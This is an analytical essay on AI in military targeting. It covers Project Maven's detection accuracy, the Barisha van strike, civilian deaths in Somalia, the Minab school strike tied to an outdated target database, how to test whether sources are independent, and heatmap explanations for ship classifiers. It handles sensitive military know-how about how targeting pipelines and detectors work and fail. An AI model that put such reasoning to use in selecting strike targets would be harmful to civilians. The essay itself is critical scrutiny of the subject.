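Suppose a well-calibrated detector labels something on a road at night "vehicle, 92%". There is an 8% chance that it is something else, such as a shed or a shadow. The score does not indicate who is inside, because fighters and civilians drive the same kinds of van and the developers' labels did not distinguish between them.

The chance that the object is an enemy vehicle is the chance that it is a vehicle multiplied by the share of vehicles on that road that belong to the enemy. If the detector gives the van 92% and one vehicle in 50 belongs to the enemy, the chance is 0.92 × 0.02, or 1.8%. A better detector that gave the van 99% would raise this to 2.0%. If fighting has just broken out nearby and one vehicle in four belongs to the enemy, the chance is 23%, but the increase comes from what people know about the road, not from the detector. Some software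 also shows a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a score, but the heatmap doesn't show whether the van belongs to the enemy.

A correct "tank" label is much stronger evidence of a military target than a correct "car" label, because civilians don't drive tanks. It leaves only a few questions, such as whether the tank is a wreck, a decoy or friendly. Detectors are therefore better suited to a war between armies than to a campaign against fighters who travel in ordinary cars.

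More capable image models do not necessarily solve the problem, even when signs of protection are visible. In November 2026 the research group Vals AI published a test of 14 current general-purpose models on simulated and real drone pictures from Ukraine. According to an Albanian news report, Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, some models repeatedly marked ambulances, civilian vehicles and medics treating the wounded as targets, and also failed to recognise soldiers with their hands up as protected. Maven was not tested, and Vals AI notes that the test does not measure targeting accuracy in real combat.

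### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, retells an account from Manson's book in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

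Three men were in the van. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Helicopter fire killed his two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The military says that the van showed hostile intent and that the men ignored warning shots. NPR obtained the confidential review behind that account by suing the Pentagon, and describes it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 p.m. the van approached a junction where American forces had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before an aircraft fired across the road some 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculates that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would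 have had two or three seconds to react.

At that speed, the van had already been on the road for about 25 seconds without anybody trying to stop it. It was now about 180 metres from the troops, less than half a minute away, and they could not rule out a car bomb, so the commander was under real pressure. But if Maven detected the van before anyone saw it, the detection mainly gave the troops more time, which they could have used to fire a warning earlier. NPR's account of the review does not mention Maven, so it is unclear when the detection reached the commander.

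The detection was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. Whether the men were fighters depended on other evidence, and the review contained little of it. A pilot thought explosions after the first hit showed there were weapons on board, as American forces also claimed after the Kabul strike, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. An early claim that someone had fired from the van was wrong. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with whatever intelligence supported calling the men "unlawful enemy belligerents", but US Central Command later found no record that anyone wrote it.

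The military nevertheless judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat, partly because photographs of the van lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, notes that social media sites routinely strip this information. Airwars found no requirement for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from the military's reviewers.

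Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting. In NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), Central Command said the review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Barakat's lawyers had sent receipts showing that he was transporting olives to a press in the days before the raid. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon has never released the review's results.

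Official records list the van as a correct target. If the Barisha men were farm labourers, that classification is wrong, and anyone who used the records to evaluate Maven or train its successor would repeat the mistake.

### How often Maven was right

Special operators in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. Kraus reports that they later found the models helpful at times, and that during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar scenery doesn't easily explain the errors.

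Manson's book also gives lower figures for the first generation, with a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures in its summary of The Intercept's version of the investigation.

The best-known comparison of Maven with people is also several years old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow.

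These figures don't all measure the same thing. "More than half of detections wrong" means precision was below 50%. "Identifies a tank 60% of the time" most naturally means Maven recognised 60 tanks out of 100, which leaves out how many other vehicles it called tanks. If it also labelled ten lorries as tanks, 86% of its tank identifications were correct, but with 200 mislabelled lorries only 23% were. "Detection accuracy" could refer to either measure or a combination of the two.

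A detector that does worse than people can still be useful to them. If soldiers miss 16% of tanks and Maven misses 40%, and their misses are independent, only 6.4% of tanks escape both. The true figure would be higher, because a camouflage net that hides a tank from a soldier often hides it from the software too. But the man in the bushes and the van at Barisha show that the software sometimes detects what people miss. The false alarms also add up, and someone has to check them. One officer described his part to Manson as rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

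Image models have improved much since then, so none of these numbers should be used to describe Maven today. Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 do not seem to be public. The programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy tests count boxes, but what matters is the harm to civilians, which Shabibi tried to measure. Manson reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes. Airwars compiles these records from official statements, local and international news, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for the deaths per strike and the changes, which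 are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average death toll per strike, which one or two very bad attacks could explain. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, roughly from 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap this large about three times in ten if the underlying risk had not changed.

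The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the entire campaign since 2007, fewer than the 104 in these four years. This is most likely because the 91 covers only strikes that the US declared or probably carried out, while the 104 includes deaths from more doubtful ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, US Africa Command maintained in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International had just reported 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes.

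Even with perfect counts, it would be difficult to attribute the rise to Maven because other things changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer had to meet the "near certainty" standard set in 2013. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

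Strikes in Somalia had also increased before Maven arrived. Mail & Guardian gives Amnesty's counts as 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The steepest increase came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for only the last weeks of the year. The operators also began by disconnecting it, so Maven was not in use for part of the "after" period.

Some of the deaths after December 2017 can be explained without AI. In April 2018 a strike killed a woman, Luul, and her daughter Mariam. The Intercept (2023), drawing on the Pentagon's investigation, reported that the Americans watching had mistaken them for one adult man. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia that year says there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes".

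The Intercept (2025) notes that civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. This fits the explanation that the rule changes caused the rise, but it does not rule out Maven, which reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, and Afghanistan the following year. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study of 884 operations that linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes. That study also used Airwars' data, so it is not independent confirmation.

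The rule changes therefore explain the rise better than Maven does. Maven may still have contributed, because it was meant to find more targets faster, and more strikes at the same risk per strike mean more deaths. The Intercept accepts that other factors played a part and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Its finding that there is no evidence of reduced harm is fair, but with so many causes mixed together, a benefit from Maven would be as hard to identify as a harm. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures.

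A proper test would require records of which strikes began with a detection, and the military may not have kept them. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts that an official at Central Command had said at the time that computer vision was helping to identify threats. When Airwars (2026) asked about specific strikes, a spokesperson replied that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in them.

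Full records from Somalia alone might still cover too few strikes. Detecting a change in risk from one strike in seven to one in five with the usual statistical reliability requires more than 600 strikes with Maven and as many without. The counts by president in The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* add up to about 520 American strikes there since the early 2000s. The campaign has since grown, with at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December. But Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so outsiders now have less data to compare.

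### Using detection to find civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection saves lives because software can notice civilians whom people miss. The Kabul strike of August 2021, which did not involve Maven, killed ten Afghans. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone video feeds sooner.

He could be right about part of what went wrong. A child appeared on the video shortly before the launch, and a detector that boxed the child as a "person" might have made the strike cell stop. The detector could also have boxed the containers, but it could not have shown that they held water. The cell would still have believed it was following a bomber, and might have decided that the threat to the airport outweighed the risk to a child.

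Researchers at CNA, a US research organisation, examined thousands of incidents to identify how civilians had come to harm and where software could help (*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, 2022). In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Object detection can help observers notice civilians they would otherwise miss, but it helps much less when observers see civilians clearly and mistake them for fighters, as the military may have done at Barisha.

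Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes tools Palantir built for this purpose. One searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other sites on the military's no-strike list, along with any other data the user selects. Another scans photos, videos and reports for signs of civilians who are there temporarily, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds. These functions depend on the search radius, data and number of checks the user chooses.

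Looking for civilians, like looking for hostages, calls for a lower threshold than looking for targets. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody is in a courtyard, and that at a high threshold the detector misses 30% of people and raises no false alarms. If it detects nobody, there is still an 11% chance that someone is there. If a lower threshold cuts the misses to 5% but raises a false alarm in one empty courtyard in five, the chance that someone is there when the detector finds nobody falls to under 3%. A force that uses one display threshold for both jobs will get at least one of them wrong. No threshold will reveal a family under a roof, which is where many of the civilians in Gaza died.

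Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help militaries reduce civilian casualties but sees a tension between its speed and checking thoroughly who is in the area. The retired general David Deptula welcomes such tools partly because strikes used to take so long to approve. Planners told him in 2015 that some targets in Syria took more than 45 days because the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that gives commanders more assurance could therefore lead them to approve strikes they would once have refused. In Somalia, the number of strikes grew so much that total civilian deaths would have risen by about a fifth even if better detection had halved the deaths per strike.

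## The Minab school strike: when several sources repeat one error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, while children were inside. The building had become a school by then, but American intelligence had listed it for years as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so nobody needed a detector to find it.

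Saturday is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes teachers phoning parents to fetch their children after news of bombs falling on Tehran. The missiles hit at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They were Tomahawks, and as far as outsiders know, the United States is the only country in the war that operates them. Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports two missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three, and the Associated Press could not establish the number.

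The reported death tolls also differ. Airwars (2026) gives a minimum of 157 people, 123 children and 34 adults, all identified by name. Its upper estimate is 168, according to the Associated Press. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media settled on 168. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives the same figure in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), but it took the number from Iran's Press TV, so it is not a second count. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported more than 170 in May. Airwars' minimum is the best supported figure because it identified each person by name.

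### The building and its record

The old classification had once been correct, as satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in a single compound. Over the next three years, according to Just Security, a fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Markings for a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls got blue and pink decorations. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings. The school was also easy to find online, as the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates.

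In February 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the military's main target database, still classified the building as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but logged a remark about them in a system with no connection to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

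The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that a surveillance tool picked up the changes but the finding never reached the database. This finding could be the analyst's note described differently, in which case the military missed one warning rather than two.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, because images that old would date from 2019, after the walls and play markings appeared. Either the images were older than reported and staff had failed to collect new ones, or the images did show a school and nobody looked at them carefully enough to recognise it.

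### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets, and The New Indian Express reported that staff had to assess the list within days because negotiations with Iran had collapsed. CNN reported that analysts could not update all the records in time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN's sources also said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency".

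If an analyst needs an hour to check a building's record against a recent picture, 20 analysts can check 1,000 buildings in 50 hours, or just over four 12-hour shifts. That is a rough guess, and the same analysts had other work. But a school does not move, so staff could have made the comparison at any time in the previous nine years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, makes a similar point in NDTV's account of the Bloomberg report. She says that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when the side with the planned targets chooses when to start.

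American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, carried out the vetting.

The Pentagon's civilian-protection teams might also have asked about the site, but Hegseth's cuts had reduced them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica had put the command's civilian-protection staff at 16, so the two outlets may be counting different posts. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning. Bloomberg's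 sources do not know whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

The cuts also stopped work on the military's no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for updating them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. If a planner had searched it and found no school in Minab, that would have been weak evidence that no school was there.

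### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs and supports the work between the first intelligence reports and the final reviews. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking them against the aims of an operation. People involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

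The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets that were recommended for the first day, probably because planners had put the Guard's naval division high on their list. Such a ranking reflects how much a strike would help if the record is right. In the cost rule, it bears on *B*, the benefit of a correct strike, but does not change *p*, the probability that the target is lawful. A reader who sees a site near the top of the list could easily take its rank as a sign that both are high.

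Reports disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives it the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents, and says language models cannot yet make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in choosing the target. None of these accounts describes what Claude produced about the Minab building, if anything. Even an accurate summary of the DIA's record would have repeated its classification of the building.

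The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain where the expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

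This misunderstanding matters because people draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. Suppose one record in ten is out of date, and staff believe that the software catches nine out of ten of these without raising false alarms. When no warning appears, they can reasonably assume that the record has about a 1% chance of being out of date. If the software makes no such check, the chance is still 10%. Failing to act because a machine gave no alert is one form of automation bias, but the first mistake here was a false belief about what the machine did.

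### Whether the software was at fault

No published evidence shows that a model's score caused the error. Nobody has reported that Maven computed an identification score for the building, and the false classification predates the system. People disagree about whether the software contributed in some other way.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who build target lists over many years. They say the Guard complex was a planned target, which lawyers would have reviewed and staff would have checked again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An internet search would have been enough to reveal the error, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make it, since AI can compare satellite images and absorb far more information than the current human-led system.

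That argument is more convincing about what software could do than about what it did. According to the same account, reviewers who noticed something odd about a site could send it to computer vision software, which would compare old and new images for changes. Because a reviewer had to notice something odd first, the software would be little help in finding changes that people overlook.

The officials Bloomberg interviewed had taken part in the Pentagon's inquiry, while several of Semafor's sources, speaking a few weeks after the strike, were describing usual practice. Bloomberg's account is therefore better evidence of what happened inside Central Command, although its sources are also anonymous and the inquiry's report is still secret. The officials listed too much reliance on Maven as one of several failures, along with the haste, the poor data and the staffing cuts. Palantir maintains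 there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since everyone quoted accepts that people created the wrong record and failed to correct it. Bloomberg's sources add that some staff then checked less carefully because they trusted software to check for them. That is also a human mistake, though the software made it possible. Just Security suggests that a system which took in the old classification without verifying it may have made the error look like the result of confident analysis. This is plausible, but confirming it would require records of what Central Command's staff saw on their screens.

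Palantir's position is harder to accept because the company was less modest about the campaign's successes. In March its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that people would remember the war as the first large operation "really driven" by AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). A firm can fairly take credit for speed and refuse blame for its customer's data, but speed was still part of the problem, because a process that takes minutes leaves fewer chances for someone to look the building up.

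Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, puts the responsibility on commanders. According to The Decoder, he told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### What counts as corroboration

Many people handled the Minab target. American doctrine gives intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders a part in the process, and according to The New Indian Express, confidence in the classification stayed high from one stage to the next. How much the approval of several professionals should raise confidence depends on where each of them got the information.

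Corroboration is confirmation from a source whose errors do not depend on the first source's errors. Suppose a building has a 10% chance of being a real target, or odds of 1 to 9. An agent then reports that it is a target, and such a report is nine times as likely if the building is a real target as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by nine, which gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. A second report of the same strength, from someone with no connection to the first agent, multiplies the odds by nine again, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%.

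If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 50%, because once the first report existed, the copy was equally likely to appear whether or not the target was real. An analyst who doesn't know about the copying will still calculate 90%. Five reports that look independent would raise the probability from 10% to 99.98%, but if four of them are copies of the first, the correct figure is still 50%.

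Real sources are often partly dependent. In the table below, an independent report identifies the building as a target 90% of the time if it is one and 10% of the time if it isn't. The second source sometimes assesses the building independently and sometimes repeats the first report, and the reader cannot tell which.

| Chance that the second report copies the first | Probability of a real target after both reports |
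|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a one-in-four chance that one source copied another raises the error rate among confirmed targets to 26%, compared with 10% if the sources are independent.

At Minab, Central Command's officers reportedly created the coordinates from the DIA's data. The site then entered Maven under the DIA's classification, and a lawyer who relied on that classification would have approved the target on the same basis as everyone else. Three approvals that rest on the same classification amount to one piece of evidence about what the building was. Each may still be a useful check on something else, such as the choice of weapon.

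The figure of 150 data inputs can lead to the same mistake. The system can draw on that many across a whole war, but for one building in a provincial town, most of them may contain nothing, and several of the others may repeat the main database. Corroboration depends on how many inputs independently indicate whether the building is military today.

### Testing whether sources are independent

The first test is whether different people or sensors collected the information. The coordinates fail this test because they came from the record they would have to confirm, whereas a satellite image does not depend on what was entered in the database.

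Separately collected reports do not corroborate each other if the claim has a single origin. Two intercepted callers on different phones may be repeating the same rumour, so an analyst has to trace each report back to the person who first made the claim. Interpretation can also create a shared origin. Someone who opens a new picture already labelled "Guard naval facility" may see barracks where a colleague without the label would see classrooms. One simple precaution is to have somebody describe the picture before reading the record. The Israeli army's pre-war requirement of two independent sources would ensure corroboration only if analysts counted origins rather than documents.

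The dates of the reports matter even when both of these tests are met. Imagine two agents who visited the building in 2012, never met, and both correctly reported a naval base. Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year, so that 18% have changed after ten years. If the two reports left a 90% chance that the building was military in 2012, the chance that it was still military in 2022 is about 74%, and no number of further reports from 2012 could raise it above 82%. A single change of use would make both reports false, even though both were correct when they were made.

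Corrected records also need rechecking, because sites change. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that a clinic beside the Guard's base in Minab got its own wall only in 2022 or 2023. Even if somebody had copied the analyst's 2019 note into the main database, another review would have been needed to record the clinic's change.

The last test is whether anyone searched for evidence of civilian use. Suppose that, based on the record, a building is 90% likely to be military, and that a search of recent images, maps and websites finds signs of a school 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. The chance that the building is military falls to 32% if the search finds such signs and rises to 99.4% if it finds none. Either result is useful, whereas rereading the old record leaves the figure at 90%.

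The table applies these tests to the evidence about the school.

| Evidence | Separate from the old classification? | Date | Pointed to a school? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command's coordinates | No, officers took them from it | As old as the record | No |
| Images that targeting staff reportedly used | Collected separately | About 2019, or older | Reportedly not |
| The analyst's note | Yes | 2019 | Showed that the site had changed |
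| Commercial satellite images | Yes | 2018 and later | Yes |
| The school's website | Yes | Online for years | Yes |

The note and the commercial images would have contradicted the classification, and no evidence that passes all the tests supports it. Such a conflict is more useful to a commander than another source that agrees, but only if the commander sees it. Software that merges all the evidence on a site into one entry can hide a disagreement that would have been obvious in two separate files.

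These tests are easy to apply to a school because it stays in one place and has visible signs of civilian use, such as painted walls. They are harder to apply to a man in a moving car, such as the driver in Kabul. Signs of civilian use can also be misleading, since an armed force can put weapons in a real school. An attacker who finds such signs can still investigate further, but then needs better evidence of military use than an old label.

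### The UN finding and the American response

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council had set up in 2022 to investigate Iran, reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door.

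The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed in its Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the central passage, which accuses the US of "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acting recklessly. The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a second American strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

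Reuters also reports the mission's finding that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. This finding does not appear in the accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry. If it is right, the old classification of the site as a naval base may have done further damage by making the intelligence easier to believe than it would have been about a primary school on a school day.

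Lawyers may accept the finding on verification and still dispute that the strike was a war crime. Early in the military's inquiry, Just Security found it hard to reconcile the "everything feasible" standard with using such old data for a fixed building whose conversion was visible in public images. But it concluded that a mistake from an old database falls well short of intentionally attacking a civilian object, a crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty that requires intent and knowledge. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. The mission chose a different crime, indiscriminate attack, and treated recklessness as sufficient.

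Much therefore depends on what the commanders knew and which building they knew it about. Suppose they had learned that 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets were out of date. The risk of hitting the wrong thing would be 1% for any single target, which might not seem substantial, but the chance of at least one such mistake across the whole list would be above 99.99%. CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings about outdated data, if true, shows that they knew of the risk across the list. It would support the charge of recklessness more directly if the warnings had mentioned Minab, but nobody has reported that they did.

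White House spokesperson Anna Kelly did not engage with the finding, saying instead that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that the US had left the council and gave the report no credibility. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

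The mission's report is not binding, though courts could use its evidence. In November, Iran announced legal action in the United States and four European countries, according to a Press TV report carried by Sputnik.

### Checks added since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions check for disqualifying facts and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that they have already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many outdated records the functions miss or how often they flag sound ones.

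The value of automated checks depends on what they compare. Software that only rereads the main database can find a record that contradicts itself, but the Minab record may have been consistent. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the database with public services such as Google Maps, and people to review any mismatch. This would use information with a separate origin, and would probably have identified the school, which had its own website. It would be much less effective where public maps are poor.

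Other commanders could have used the lessons of Minab during the war, but CNN's sources said Central Command "locked down" what it had learned from interviews with the people involved. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said this was because the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. The investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared in late October. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details in less than a month.

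The new functions may also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources described. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and careful staff find five of them. If software finds eight, and its misses are unrelated to those of the staff, the two checks together would leave one. If the staff stop looking and rely on the software, two remain, which is still fewer than the five that staff alone would miss. But if the software only rereads the database that contains the errors, it may find none, and all ten would remain if staff have stopped looking.

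## A ship-recognition aid: what an analyst can learn about a model's reasons

Anyone who opened the Minab record could have asked who classified the building and when. A neural network's score has no such history, because a very large number of learned values contribute to it. Developers have built tools that try to show what a score is based on. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes how a naval officer might use one. The scenario is invented, but the scores come from running a model on a real photograph that the white paper's team chose for the purpose.

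### The boat with the harpoon

A submarine on a surveillance mission scans the surface with a camera on a mast. One model finds three vessels in the picture, and a second classifies two of them as civilian. For the third, the highest score is 28%, for "training ship", followed by 20% for "patrol boat". The white paper treats training ships as civilian and patrol boats as military, so the software puts a red box around the vessel and prompts the officer for help. It also displays the harm that a mistake in either direction could do to the submarine or to civilians.

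The officer opens the analysis, and the software logs the click. Two heatmaps cover the picture, one for each label, with warm colours marking the regions that raised the score. The rigging raised the "training ship" score most, and something at the bow raised the "patrol boat" score most. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat, and orders a dive to avoid a collision.

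The heatmap highlighted the bow, but recognising the harpoon took a sharp picture and a person who knew what whaling boats look like. The decision was also easy, since diving would probably have been sensible even if the vessel had been a patrol boat.

The developers trained the classifier on the 20 most common classes in the database of Jane's Fighting Ships, a reference work on the world's navies. Such scores usually add up to 100%, and if these do, the 18 classes below the top two share 52%. If all of those were warships, the military total would be 72%, and the near tie between the top two classes would be misleading. A training ship listed in that database probably belongs to a navy too. The officer needs the total score for classes that are lawful targets and the total for classes that aren't, rather than just the two highest scores.

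Whaling boats were probably not among the 20 classes, so the model had no correct label to give. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB accept that the boat seems to have been unknown to the system and treat the similarly low scores for several classes as the sign of this.

### How software makes a heatmap

The white paper's heatmaps come from a method called RISE, which needs no access to the model's internals. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes how the software covers random parts of the picture, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this with many different masks. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), each point's value is roughly the average score over the runs in which that point stayed visible.

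In an invented and much simplified version, the software divides the boat into three regions and tries all eight ways of covering them.

| Region | Average "patrol boat" score when visible | Average when covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bow | 22% | 7.5% |
| Stern | 16% | 13.5% |
| Rigging | 12% | 17.5% |

The bow gets the warmest colour. The rigging lowers the score, but a map drawn from the first column would show it as only slightly cooler than the stern. An officer who wants to know what counts against "patrol boat" also needs the second column.

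Grad-CAM, a very common alternative, uses the network's internal values. An image network turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for one class depends on each grid, weights the grids accordingly and adds them up to make a map. It then discards the negative values (*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, 2026), so the map doesn't show what counts against the label.

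### Finding a model that has learned the background

Heatmaps are most useful when they highlight something that should not affect the answer. If most of a developer's photographs of patrol boats came from one naval harbour, a ship classifier could learn to recognise the harbour.

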